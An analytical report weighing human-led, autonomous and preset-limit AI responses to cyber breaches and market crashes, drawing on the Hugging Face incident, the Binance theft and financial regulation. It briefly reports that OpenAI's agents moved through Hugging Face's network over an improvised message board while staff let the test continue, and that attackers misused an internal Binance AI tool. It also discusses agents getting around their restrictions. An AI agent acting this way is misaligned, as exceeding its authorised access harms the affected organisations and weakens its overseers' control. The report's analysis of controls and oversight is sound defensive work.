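OpenAI's staff had a chance to intervene earlier. On June 27, twelve days before the first recorded action in the Hugging Face timeline, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents. Axios reports that responders traced the activity to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network, and that staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI has since said some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

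Here the alert reached people, who investigated it and made the wrong decision. Acting faster wouldn't have helped. Supporters of human-led response can fairly reply that an AI might have made the same mistake, and that OpenAI's staff were judging a test rather than an attack on their company. But the episode weakens the assumption that a person who sees the evidence will correct the error, even without considering the effects of severe time pressure.

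It also left open who should be held responsible for the result. Schneier asks why the US government isn't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Alabama's attorney general has sent the company a subpoena. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which Lee co-wrote, lists liability among the unresolved questions. It also calls for every agent to have a named human owner and for companies to decide in advance who can shut an agent down. Those rules make sense for defensive agents too, and a company could adopt them without requiring approval for each action.

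### What carries over to a market crash

Nobody has published a comparable account of AI helping people through a market crash, and the Hugging Face results carry over only in part. The company held most of the evidence itself and recovered some of the intruder's logs. In a crash, the records are spread among exchanges, brokers, funds and clearing houses, and each firm sees mainly its own orders. AI could help regulators read those records faster, but they would still have to collect them. AI is therefore unlikely to cut the five months regulators needed after the 2010 flash crash to a few hours.

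Quick analysis also does less to limit losses in a market crash than in a cyber breach. At Hugging Face, finding a stolen credential let staff cancel it. Finding out who started a wave of selling doesn't reverse the sales, although it could help an exchange decide which clearly mistaken trades to cancel.

Paging someone within minutes would have achieved little in the flash crash, which was over almost as quickly. People can lead the response to such a fast fall only if a circuit breaker stops trading first. In the slower crisis of March 2020, officials had days to decide on emergency lending. Using AI to gather evidence and compare options for them would fit the broad version well.

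Limiting AI to recommendations is less of a safeguard in markets than in cybersecurity. An analyst who doubts a warning about a laptop can inspect it, but a fund manager who doubts a recommendation to sell has to guess what other investors will do while the price keeps falling. If many managers get the same recommendation and approve it, they will deepen the crash just as AI agents trading for them would have.

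## The case for machine action within limits set in advance

At Hugging Face, software could safely have stopped a single data-processing job by itself, but cutting off a whole cluster required a person's judgement. The middle position makes this split a general policy. People decide in advance which actions a machine may take immediately, and any other action needs a person's approval.

Many people on the other two sides already accept part of this position. Even Aubley keeps human approval for high-value systems, and hardly anyone wants an official to approve each five-minute pause in a stock. They disagree about where to set the limits, and about whether an agent or only a fixed rule should act within them.

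### Sorting actions by their consequences

Slankamenac, the AI lead at Dariel, told IT-Online that companies should automate actions according to their consequences. A company should consider how easily staff could undo an action, how much of the organisation it would affect, and whether it changes who has access to what. An agent can isolate one laptop with little or no approval. It needs explicit permission for actions that are harder to undo, affect more of the organisation or change more access, and the company should rule some actions out entirely.

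The table applies this rule to five actions, including two from markets, which Slankamenac doesn't discuss.

| Action | Can staff undo it? | Whom does it affect? | Does it change access? | Reasonable limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate one laptop | Yes, within minutes | One employee | Only for that laptop | The machine acts at once |
| Disable an administrator's account | Yes, if another administrator can still log in | Everyone who relies on that account | Yes, a great deal | The machine suspends it briefly and a person decides the rest |
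| Stop one trading algorithm | Partly: staff can restart it, but missed trades are gone | The firm and those who trade with it | No | The machine acts at once and a person restarts it |
| Sell a fund's shares in a falling market | No | Everyone who holds those shares | No | The machine sells up to a cap and a person decides beyond it |
| Shut down a payment system | Slowly, and late payments may do lasting harm | Customers, shops and other banks | Yes, for everyone | A named senior person decides |

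The administrator's account is the hardest of these cases. It gives access to many other machines, which makes it valuable to an intruder and delay risky, but disabling the wrong account could lock out the people who have to respond. Slankamenac would require approval if protecting such accounts is a high priority for the company. As a compromise, the agent could suspend the account for ten minutes and page someone to either disable it properly or restore it. Similarly, a machine could hold unusually large payments for 15 minutes instead of shutting down the whole payment system.

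Trading algorithms sell shares all day without human approval. Each sale is small, and the danger comes from the total, so limiting the size of each sale isn't enough.

The rule also leaves out the harm from waiting, D, and uses only the harm from acting wrongly, F. The calculation for false alarms compared the two. For a laptop, F is so small that D hardly matters. For a payment system, F is enormous, but D may be enormous too if an attacker is sending out fraudulent transfers, and the machine would still wait under the rule. A company could compare F and D when it sets the limits, though it would have to estimate D for attacks that haven't happened yet.

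### Time limits, rollback and caps

Limits can also cover how long an action lasts and how often the machine may repeat it. Microsoft's automatic isolation of a laptop, for example, expires after a set time, so a laptop that nobody has cleaned by then returns to the network still infected. Designers therefore have to decide what should happen when no person responds. A trading pause should end by itself, since keeping a market closed harms its participants, but a malfunctioning trading algorithm should stay off until somebody has looked at it.

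With automatic rollback, the software saves the old settings before it acts, checks what happened, and restores those settings if it made a mistake, such as cutting off the payroll server. This works well for changes to firewall rules and user accounts. It can't retrieve data that an intruder stole before the block or while the old settings were back in place, and it can't reverse trades in a market.

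A cap limits how many times the machine may act before a person must step in. Suppose a faulty detector marks all 3,000 of a company's laptops as infected. If the agent may isolate only 20 an hour, 20 employees lose part of an afternoon's work while someone investigates. Without the cap, the whole company stops work. But the same cap would have been disastrous in the 2024 ransomware attack in which Microsoft says its software saved more than 2,000 devices in the first wave.

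No single cap suits both cases. The company could let the person on call raise it, but that person might answer too late to stop fast ransomware. The company might do better to base the cap on the evidence, setting it low for suspicious logins and much higher when several machines have visibly started encrypting their files.

The agent must not be able to change any of these limits. Slankamenac points out that an agent told in its prompt not to disable a privileged account will probably obey, but that important actions need a stronger safeguard. The account the agent runs under should lack the permission, or the workflow should stop until a person approves. Similarly, a customer's trading agent can't raise its own credit limit, because the broker controls the order checks.

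### What the cyber agencies advised in May 2026

On May 1, 2026, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on AI agents from six cyber agencies in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and New Zealand. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access.

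The agencies' sorting rule is close to Slankamenac's, which is some reassurance that the idea isn't just a vendor's. They want organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. A person should approve high-impact actions beforehand, and the agencies suggest requiring approval for system resets, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. The people who design or run the system, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Several agents might check one another when the stakes are moderate, but a person should also check when the stakes are high.

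The agencies would also hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. Deleting a log file affects hardly anyone at the time, but it destroys evidence needed to analyze the incident afterward. In one of their hypothetical examples, a malicious insider asks an agent that installs security patches to also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does so because nobody restricted its permissions to patching.

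The guidance covers agents in general and has no separate rules for agents that respond to breaches, so it is not entirely clear how it applies to them. Isolating one laptop may well count as low-risk. But an agent that can isolate any laptop in the company needs wide permissions and has to read sensitive logs, so a strict reader could conclude that the agencies advise against using one at all.

The guidance also recommends that agents stop and call a person in uncertain situations. That is a safe default for an agent that books meetings or sorts invoices, but during a breach nearly everything is uncertain, and the intruder carries on while the agent waits. A security team following this advice could have the agent take a small, reversible step before calling someone, but the guidance doesn't make this option explicit.

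The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving agents limited access at first, extending it in stages, and withdrawing it after failures. Until standards mature, they advise organisations to put resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency. This is a conservative version of the middle position, and it is not binding on companies.

### What binding rules already require

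Trading firms have to follow limits set in advance. The US market access rule, SEC Rule 15c3-5 (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011), requires brokers to check single orders and to apply a preset credit or capital threshold to each customer's total orders and another to their own. Brokers must review the controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

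The rule applies equally to orders from a person, a fixed algorithm or an AI agent, so it covers an agent that trades through a US broker during a crash. But its financial thresholds protect the broker from ruin and do little to protect the market from a fall, because a thousand agents could all sell at once while each stays well within its limit.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, requires firms to set limits before they deploy a trading algorithm. These limits cover how many securities it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it builds up and how many exchanges it uses. Firms must also count how often a strategy repeats. After a preset number of repetitions, the system switches itself off, and only a designated member of staff can switch it on again.

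RTS 6 also requires a kill function, which lets the firm immediately cancel any or all of its orders that haven't yet traded. The firm must be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market, because a big buyer suddenly disappearing can be as harmful as a wave of selling. The trader in charge and an independent risk team must both monitor trading in real time, and alerts must arrive within five seconds of a problem. The law therefore already combines automatic limits with human supervision, without requiring anyone to approve each order.

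These standards cover algorithms that make investment decisions as well as those that only execute them, so they would almost certainly apply to an AI agent that decides what to buy or sell and sends the orders automatically. They would not cover a central bank's lending system, because they apply to investment firms.

The EU AI Act has a broader subject but probably covers fewer emergency agents. Its rule on human oversight, the European Commission's *Article 14*, applies only to AI systems the Act classes as high-risk. People must be able to understand such a system's limits, override its output, halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. Oversight must match the system's risks and autonomy. Except under a special rule for identifying people by their faces or other bodily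 features, Article 14 doesn't require a person to confirm each decision, so human supervision could satisfy it.

Most security agents seem to fall outside the EU's high-risk class. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's reading of draft EU guidelines, concludes that AI used solely for cybersecurity doesn't count as high-risk under the critical infrastructure heading. The European Commission's example is a system that watches an energy grid's networks for intruders, but that system only alerts staff and has no connection to the equipment that runs the grid. An agent that could disconnect a power station's controls would be harder to classify.

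The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July to narrow the class further. A component now counts as having a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but not trading, so Article 14 probably doesn't cover a fund's trading agent either.

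Even where the article applies, halting in a safe state is harder than it sounds. If someone presses stop when an agent has isolated half of the infected machines, the other half can keep spreading the infection. The designers would have to decide beforehand whether the agent should finish the job, undo it or freeze.

### Who answers for the agent's actions

In trading, the firm is responsible for what its software does. The European Commission makes an investment firm fully responsible for meeting its obligations even when it bought the software from someone else, so the firm can't satisfy the regulator by blaming the vendor's software. In the US, a broker's chief executive signs a yearly certificate, which links a named person to the broker's responsibility.

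None of these rules specifies who is responsible when a security agent wrongly shuts down a system such as a hospital's records. Under general law, it would probably be the organisation that deployed the agent. Better Markets, a US advocacy group for financial regulation, cites a case in which Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy. The airline argued that the chatbot was legally separate from the company, but a tribunal disagreed and made the airline pay. The group also quotes the law professor Deborah DeMott, who holds that an AI system cannot be an agent in the legal sense. It is a tool, and the company using it is responsible for what it does.

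Better Markets, a group that wants tighter rules, predicts that courts will eventually hold companies liable for harm their AI agents cause, even if no one intended or foresaw it. But liability for a refund is very different from liability for a hospital outage. When agents from several vendors interact, the developer, the data provider and the company using them may also have to share the blame. The model-risk guidance that US bank regulators updated in April 2026 does not cover AI agents.

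Holding a company liable is easier than identifying who inside it made the mistake. The middle position makes those people easier to identify. If the agent did harm while staying within its limits, the people who set the limits have to explain them. If it exceeded its limits, the people who built and tested the controls have to explain why. Both groups had time to think about their decisions and could write down their reasons. Under human approval, the blame may fall on whoever was on call at 3 a.m. and had two minutes to read the request.

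### The Bank of England and market-wide kill switches

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, supported the case for preset limits in finance at a European Central Bank forum on June 30, 2026. In her speech, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), she said that relying on human approval for every agent action is "unlikely to be realistic". She also conceded that existing regulatory frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and may need more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability.

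Breeden was speaking about agents that trade or make payments, so her remark is weak evidence about security teams. It is also partly a forecast, because she said trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research. She worried that this could change quickly, and that agents responding alike to the same trigger could worsen a bad day in the market.

Limits on each firm are not enough. Breeden wants regulators to ask whether the financial system as a whole can observe and contain what the agents do, as well as whether each firm uses its models well. She said the simulations the Bank is running with other central banking institutions could explore whether markets need a kill switch or a similar guardrail to curb or halt trading everywhere when faulty AI models set off a crash. She also suggested building public policy goals into the agents' objectives. That seems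 a weaker safeguard because, as she warned in the same speech, those objectives may drift.

The Bank has not settled how such a switch would work. A firm's kill function stops only that firm. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges in the EU to have a kill function too, but it cancels a particular member's orders, for example after a regulator has suspended that member. A circuit breaker stops everyone, but it responds to price moves whatever their cause.

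To use a switch that stops faulty AI, someone would have to judge within minutes that the models were wrong to sell. If a large bank really has failed, the selling may be justified. The switch could stop only AI agents and let other traders continue. This may be feasible because EU firms must already be able to identify the algorithm behind each order. But AI agents may also be doing much of the buying, so stopping them could leave even fewer buyers.

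The Bank was under some pressure to act. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns* reports that a committee of British MPs had criticised the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority in January for a "wait-and-see approach" to AI. The two regulators agreed in April to take steps.

Since the speech, the discussion has continued in a group of bankers, technologists and academics that Breeden co-chairs. At the group's June meeting, recorded in the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members noted that human approval may not be practical everywhere. One of the group's workshops recommended keeping agents' actions within clearly defined limits, and another proposed that firms prepare controls in advance to contain each type of failure. The minutes record the members' opinions and don't commit the Bank to anything.

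In November, Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). Later that month, the full committee examined what might happen when many agents respond to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

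### When the limits don't fit the emergency

The main objection to letting machines act within preset limits is that the emergency may look nothing like what people imagined when they set the limits. In a breach, the limits are likely to be too tight. A company that planned for one infected laptop at a time may face 2,000 at once, or the intruder may be on the one server the agent is not allowed to touch.

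Limits that suit normal trading may be too loose in a crash. A fund can sell $10 million of shares on an ordinary afternoon with little effect on the price, but the same sale may push the price down sharply when most buyers have left. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to adjust their risk limits as prices and the ease of trading change. If a firm automates those adjustments, a machine is partly setting the limits.

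Opponents can also learn the limits. An attacker who knows that the agent may isolate 20 machines an hour could set off 20 false alarms and then begin the real attack. Danielsson's warning about central bank lending, that AI is good at exploiting known, unchanging rules, applies equally here. A company could reduce this risk by keeping its limits secret and varying them, but a regulator can hardly do the same with rules that every trading firm has to follow.

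Supporters of preset limits reply that a limit is enough if it stops the machine and brings in a person when events leave the range its designers expected. That person can then widen the limit. RTS 6, for example, lets a firm send an order that its controls have blocked, but only for that trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk team must verify the request, and a designated person must authorise it.

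Firms can also test the limits before an emergency. Members of the Bank of England's consortium favour wargaming, in which a firm simulates a crisis and feeds its systems data they haven't processed before. EU trading firms must already run yearly stress tests at twice the highest volume of the previous six months. If those months were quiet, though, the test volume may be far below that of a crash.

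This reply works quite well for breaches. If the limit is too tight, the agent still contains the first 20 machines, which is better than having it wait for approval from the start. The reply works less well for crashes, because if the limit is too loose, no one is called in. Each fund stays within its own limit, and prices fall anyway. The reply also assumes that the person who gets the call can understand the situation and choose a better limit in a few minutes, which supporters of human-led response must also assume.

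### The factual questions that divide the three positions

Much of the disagreement is about facts, and evidence could settle at least some of it:

- **How much does a delay of a few minutes cost?** If it costs little, people can lead the response. If most of the damage happens before anyone can answer a page, machines have to take at least the first steps.
- **Can fixed rules do the job?** If circuit breakers and firewall blocks stop most of the damage, there is less reason to accept an agent's unpredictability.
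- **How often do AI agents identify the problem correctly and choose the right fix?** Autonomous action needs a high rate even for unfamiliar emergencies. Preset limits can tolerate more mistakes, provided they are small ones.
- **Do the limits hold when an agent goes wrong?** If agents with real permissions get around their restrictions, the middle position loses much of its appeal.
- **Do many agents acting at once make a crash worse?** If so, limits on each firm won't be enough, however carefully the firm sets them.
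- **Can people catch a machine's mistakes under time pressure?** If they mostly approve whatever they see, human approval adds delay without adding much safety.

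## What a delay of minutes costs

On October 29, 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and most of it left in about 20 minutes. That speed makes the theft a hard test of whether people can respond in time. It is also unusually easy to check, because cryptocurrency payments are recorded on blockchains, shared ledgers that anyone can read. Outsiders can time each theft to the minute and compare it with what Binance's staff were doing.

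### Months of preparation

Binance published an initial incident report on November 3. According to Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026), which quotes the report, the attack began in June, when an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets installed a tampered copy of a common programming tool. Security staff noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned his role and his colleagues' names. In September they posed as recruiters and persuaded a second engineer to run a coding test on his work computer. The test installed malware that Binance's security software missed.

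On October 20, the attackers used that computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take over the computers of two wallet engineers. Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack* points out that the report doesn't explain how they used the AI tool. On one of the engineers' computers, they found a token, a kind of digital pass, that let them run their own programs on Binance's servers. They used the token nine days later.

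Minutes mattered only because every earlier defence had failed. An alert at any time in those nine days would have left people enough time to respond, even if they had taken a day to agree on what to do.

### Twenty minutes on October 29

Binance keeps some of its customers' money in hot wallets, which stay online so that withdrawals go through quickly. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) explains that no person approves each payment. Software checks the request, and a signing service signs it with the wallet's key. The attackers got into the signing service and, without stealing any keys, used it to sign payments to themselves outside the normal withdrawal process, according to Tom's Hardware's *$6 billion Binance heist began with fake job interviews*.

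Crypto Valley Journal's *Inside the Binance hack* gives a timeline based on data from TRM Labs and Elliptic, two firms that trace stolen cryptocurrency. The running totals below are rough sums of its figures, except the 20:40 total, which is Binance's own count at the time.

| Time (UTC) | What happened | Stolen so far |
|---|---|---|
| 20:05 to 20:09 | Five wallets send XRP, a cryptocurrency, to a single address | $0.3 billion |
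| 20:10 | Wallets on two smaller blockchains start paying out | $0.4 billion |
| 20:20 to 20:22 | The bitcoin wallet and a large wallet on the Tron blockchain pay out; Binance detects the breach | $2.5 billion |
| 20:24 | The attackers empty the main Ethereum wallet and draw on a second one | $5.2 billion |
| 20:38 | An outside researcher contacts Tether, which issues a digital dollar | |
| 20:40 | Binance's count passes $6 billion | Over $6 billion |
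| About 21:05 | Tether and another issuer, Circle, begin freezing stolen funds | |
| 23:56 | Last theft | $6.3 billion |
| 00:10 | Binance cancels the attackers' access to the Ethereum wallet | |

The attackers stole about $400 million in the first 15 minutes, then about $4.8 billion in the next five, or nearly $1 billion a minute.

More than half of that $4.8 billion left in a single transaction. Since May 2025, an Ethereum wallet has been able to sign a permission that lets a program move its money. The permission must carry the wallet's next transaction number. Binance's main wallet made payments so often that this number changed every few seconds, so the attackers submitted fifty permissions with consecutive numbers, one of which matched. These submissions moved no money and cost about $15 in network fees, according to The Straits Times' *Hackers paid US$15 to drain US$2.5b from Binance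 in one hit*. About three and a half minutes later, the attackers' program took $2.5 billion.

Binance puts the total at $6.34 billion, TRM Labs at $6.36 billion and Elliptic at $6.43 billion, though Elliptic counted eleven blockchains and TRM counted ten.

### Fifteen minutes without an alarm

Mint's *Behind the scenes of crypto's biggest nightmare* reports that Binance's security team detected the breach at around 4:20 p.m. in New York (20:20 UTC), when more than $1 billion had gone. This fits the blockchain record, which shows that the bitcoin wallet had just paid out $1.47 billion. Mint gives the Abu Dhabi time as 11:20 p.m., which is an hour too early.

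By then, 15 minutes had passed since the first suspicious payments. Five wallets had sent almost $300 million to one address, and each had kept sending until it reached its minimum balance. If someone had received an alert at 20:09, they could have spent ten minutes deciding and still stopped the wallets before the bitcoin left. Binance would have lost about $400 million instead of $6.3 billion.

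From 20:20 onwards, people were too slow. Someone who took ten minutes from then would have acted almost six minutes after the $2.5 billion transaction. Software that responded in 128 seconds, as Microsoft's did at QNET, could have acted before that transaction, though too late to save the bitcoin. It would also have had to choose the right action, because the attackers already had the permission they needed by 20:21, and stopping the signing service alone would not have kept them out of the main Ethereum wallet.

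The Straits Times' *Over sleepless nights, Binance fought to contain hack* reports that Binance's security and wallet teams may act on hacks without executive sign-off, so Binance didn't lose this time waiting for executives. Yi He, the co-chief executive, learned of the trouble from social media at about 20:30, and when she logged on, the teams were already trying to stop the losses. Removing a layer of approval, as many advocates of autonomous defence propose, would have gained Binance little because it had already removed the slowest one.

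### Four hours to cancel a permission

The theft continued after Binance halted withdrawals. The attackers' permission was recorded on Ethereum, so it stayed valid when Binance turned off its own systems. They took $823 million from another Binance account that the main wallet controlled, then returned to the main wallet four times to take new money as it arrived, the last time at 23:56. Based on the published totals, they took close to $300 million in those four visits.

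It isn't quite clear why money kept arriving. Binance said at the time that it had suspended both deposits and withdrawals, according to Business Today's *Binance confirms $2.54 billion frozen amid potential crypto heist*, while The Straits Times says deposits continued to flow into the wallet. Both may be true, since people can still send coins to an address after an exchange stops crediting deposits to customers. Donnelly adds that Binance's own operations kept sending funds to the wallet.

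Binance cancelled the permission at 00:10, almost four hours after the attackers planted it. The wallet used multi-party computation, in which several machines each hold part of a key and must work together to sign. This protects against the theft of a key, but no single key could cancel the permission, so the staff had to devise a procedure during the emergency. Help Net Security reports that one pending transfer went through after the cancellation, but Onchain Diary dates the last theft to 23:56.

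TRM advises exchanges to prepare and test such a procedure beforehand. An AI agent might have worked one out faster than Binance's staff, but only if it had the power to sign the wallet's transactions. Few companies would want to give an agent that power after seeing attackers use one of Binance's AI tools against the exchange.

### The decision to freeze the money

Some of the stolen money was in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold the value of a dollar. The companies that issue stablecoins can freeze the tokens at a particular address, which nobody can do with bitcoin. So the thieves hurried to exchange the stablecoins for other cryptocurrencies and accepted prices 12% to 26% below the market.

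Taylor Monahan, a researcher at the non-profit security firm SEAL, contacted Tether at 20:38. Tether replied immediately and began freezing funds less than 30 minutes later, as did Circle. By the first freezes, the thieves had converted about $786 million, or roughly $17 million a minute since the first stablecoins left at 20:20. If they traded at a steady pace, they may have converted around $500 million in the half-hour before Tether began freezing funds.

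Tether had some reason to hesitate. Tom McLouth, an analyst at the tracing firm Chainalysis, told a panel, as reported by The National, that Binance moving money between its own wallets could have triggered his team's automatic alert. Within the first hour, his team made what he called "the human decision" to label the funds as suspected stolen.

A person made that decision, but that doesn't show that only a person could have. The decision depended on whether Binance had meant to send the money, which Binance knew by about 20:20. If its security team had been able to send a verified message straight to the issuers' systems, software could have frozen the funds at once and a person could have reviewed the freeze afterwards. An issuer can lift a mistaken freeze, so wrongly freezing the funds for an hour would have inconvenienced Binance, though the inconvenience would be greater if an attacker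 learned to trigger freezes.

TRM first counted about $2.7 billion frozen, while Binance gave a figure of $3 billion. Its later incident report put the amount at $2.85 billion, or about 45% of the total, according to The Block. Frozen money is not necessarily recovered, and Binance used its own funds to cover its customers' losses.

### How fast intruders usually move

The usual measure of an attacker's speed is breakout time, the time from first getting in to reaching a second system. The 2026 Global Threat Report from CrowdStrike, a security software company, gives an average of 29 minutes for criminals in 2025, down from 48 minutes a year earlier. The fastest took 27 seconds. In another intrusion, the thieves began copying data out within four minutes of getting in. DeSouza told the RSAC panel that breakout time had fallen to under 30 seconds, which is close to CrowdStrike's fastest case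 but far below its average.

CrowdStrike measures breakout time in intrusions it observes, mostly in its customers' networks. The average covers criminals rather than government spies. It can include only intruders who moved to a second system, because those who gave up or whom defenders stopped first have no breakout time. A company also can't tell from the 29-minute average how many intruders would move to a second system within ten minutes, before a ten-minute response could stop them.

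Breakout time runs from when an intruder gets in to when they reach a second machine, but defenders can act only after an alert. If the alert comes after 20 minutes, an average intruder is nine minutes away from a second machine. At Binance, the attackers infected an engineer's computer in September, took over the next ones on October 20, and then stole $5 billion in 20 minutes. At Hugging Face, the intruders were active for days. Breakout time is a poor guide to how quickly losses will mount, and is useful mainly as a deadline for easy containment, since isolating one laptop is easier than isolating ten.

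### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

Bank runs have become much faster too. On March 8, 2023, Silicon Valley Bank, a California bank that served technology companies, announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and planned to raise capital. The next day its customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits. The bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on March 10, and regulators closed it that morning. By comparison, Washington Mutual lost $19 billion over 16 days in 2008, according to the Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure.

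If the $42 billion left over ten hours, the bank lost deposits at about $70 million a minute, less than a quarter of Binance's average rate. Unlike a thief, the customers were taking money the bank owed them, and the withdrawals did harm because the bank ran out of cash.

Ten hours is enough time for officials to meet, but not for a bank to set up the arrangements for an emergency loan. The Federal Reserve's review found that Silicon Valley Bank hadn't tested in 2022 whether it could borrow from the Fed, and that it lacked the collateral and operational arrangements to get cash quickly. Automatic lending of the kind Danielsson and Uthemann propose would have had the same difficulty, since a machine can't lend against collateral the bank hasn't delivered. Like Binance's staff, the bank needed a prepared procedure more than a quick decision.

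### A rule for when to wait

A simple rule, offered only as an illustration, can show when a delay is worthwhile. It extends the earlier comparison between the harm from waiting and the harm from containing something harmless. Suppose software raises an alarm and could either act immediately or wait for a person to decide.

- p is the chance that the alarm is real
- e is the share of the loss during the wait that acting would prevent
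- r is the loss per minute
- d is the number of minutes the person needs
- c is the cost of acting on a false alarm

Acting at once is better than waiting when the expected loss from waiting, p × e × r × d, is greater than the expected cost of a needless interruption, (1 − p) × c. The software should therefore act when p is greater than c ÷ (c + e × r × d).

Dividing Binance's $6.3 billion by 20 minutes gives an r of $315 million a minute. Suppose the person needs ten minutes, acting prevents half the loss, and a false alarm costs $50 million in lost business. Waiting through a real theft then costs 0.5 × $315 million × 10, or $1.575 billion. The threshold is 50 ÷ (50 + 1,575), or about 3%, so the software should act on any alarm that has more than about a 3% chance of being real.

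Now suppose an intruder is slowly copying files from a company's sales system, at a cost of $1,000 a minute, and shutting the system down by mistake would cost $50,000. If the delay is still ten minutes and e is unchanged, waiting costs $5,000. The threshold is 50,000 ÷ 55,000, or about 91%, so the company should nearly always wait for a person.

A ten-minute delay is absurd in one case and sensible in the other, so people are not too slow in every case. But the 3% threshold is less reliable than it looks. At that threshold, Binance would halt its wallets about 32 times for every real theft. Under the formula this breaks even, because 32 halts at $50 million each cost about as much as the theft they prevent. In practice, customers would leave long before the thirty-second halt, so c, the cost of a false alarm, would rise each time. When Binance began reopening withdrawals on November 1, outflows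 exceeded deposits by about $3.6 billion within ten hours. If a false alarm cost $1 billion, the threshold would be 39%.

Using the rule also requires a value for r before anyone can know it. At 20:09 the attackers had been taking about $74 million a minute. With that figure and the original $50 million for c, the threshold is about 12%. Nothing then indicated that the pace would rise more than tenfold. In an ordinary breach, the losses may come in jumps, with almost nothing lost until the intruder reaches the backup server.

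The rule also assumes that the person always decides correctly after d minutes. People make mistakes under pressure, which makes waiting less valuable and lowers the threshold. The rule further assumes that acting works. At 20:22, software that stopped only the signing service would have prevented much less of the loss than software that also cancelled the permission.

Finally, the rule includes only one action. A company can usually take a smaller one, such as pausing a single wallet for ten minutes while it pages someone. That reduces c far more than it reduces e, so the software can act on weaker evidence. This is the strongest argument for setting limits in advance, and it applies whether an AI agent or a fixed rule takes the smaller action.

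### Selling in a falling market

There are two problems with using the same formula for a fund that holds falling shares. If r is the fall in their value each minute, a fund losing $10 million a minute would seem to lose too much by waiting for its manager.

In a market, r depends on what everyone does, including the fund, because each sale pushes the price down. The fund's sale also passes the loss on to the buyer, so the e that the fund saves may not be a saving for the market as a whole.

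The other problem is that c is hard to know even afterwards. A company can examine a laptop and find that it was clean, but a fund that sold at the bottom knows only that prices recovered, perhaps because other funds held on.

In a crypto crash in October 2025, machines acted too soon. Blockworks' *Attack on Binance?* calls it the worst liquidation event in crypto's history, at $19 billion. Many traders had borrowed against their tokens. When such collateral is worth too little, the exchange automatically liquidates the trader, meaning it takes over the position and closes it. Binance valued three of the tokens at the prices on its own market. Between 21:13 and 21:22 UTC, more than 95% of the offers to buy and sell bitcoin on Binance disappeared. Markets for the three tokens had also dried up, and two of the tokens fell almost to zero on Binance while their prices elsewhere held up much better.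 The traders' collateral therefore looked worthless, and the system liquidated them.

Offers took most of an hour to return. The liquidation system worked as its designers intended, but it acted at full speed on a price that was wrong for less than an hour. A delay would probably have saved the liquidated traders a great deal of money, and Binance later compensated some of them. Waiting would also have been risky, because if prices had kept falling, the exchange would have held loans that the collateral no longer covered.

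### Whether a fixed cap would have been enough

Limiting how much money can leave Binance's wallets in a given time requires no AI. According to Onchain Diary, customers withdrew $4.649 billion from Binance in nine and a half hours on November 1, when many were anxious to get their money out. That is about $8 million a minute. If Binance had capped payments from all its hot wallets at $250 million in any ten minutes, about three times that rate, and stopped all signing at that cap, the XRP payments alone would have reached it by 20:09.

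The attackers bypassed the normal withdrawal process, so a cap there would have done nothing. It would have had to work inside the signing service or behind it, on a machine they couldn't control. It would also have had to block every kind of signature. The attackers took about $3.6 billion through a permission for the Ethereum wallet that specified no amount, and a limit on payments alone would have let that permission through.

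The thieves might already have collected the fifty permissions by 20:09. Hindustan Times' *North Korea behind $6.3 billion Binance crypto theft* quotes TRM as saying that they prepared them in advance. But the wallet's transaction number was changing every few seconds, so fifty numbers would cover only a few minutes. If all signing had stopped at 20:09, the number would have stopped changing, and permissions for later numbers would have been useless. TRM also recommends that exchanges reject any unexpected permission of this kind. That is also a fixed rule, and it alone would have blocked more than half of the theft.

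These two rules would probably have done as well as a good AI agent and might have been harder to deceive. They are easy to write in hindsight, but before October 29 nobody at Binance had written them, or at least nobody had put them where they would have worked. An agent might have noticed something odd about five wallets emptying into one address without having a rule for it, though a fairly ordinary alarm might have too. Since the attack, Binance has added controls on individual transactions, tightened its rules on permissions like the one the attackers used and set up emergency procedures for cancelling those permissions, according to The Straits Times. Khaleej Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview to compromise computer before $6.3-billion attack* (2026) reports that it is also spending more on AI to detect attacks.

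A thief who knew about the cap could stay just below it and take almost $25 million a minute. With r at $25 million and the other figures as before, the threshold for acting without a person rises from 3% to about 29%. The company could still lose up to $250 million if a person took ten minutes to respond, but the cap would give people time to make the decision, provided that an alarm reached them.

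A bank would find a cap much harder to use. A cap would have slowed the run on Silicon Valley Bank, but the customers withdrawing were entitled to their money and had salaries to pay. If customers know that a bank will stop paying out after the first few billion dollars, they have good reason to be among the first to withdraw.

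## Whether fixed trading halts do the job without AI

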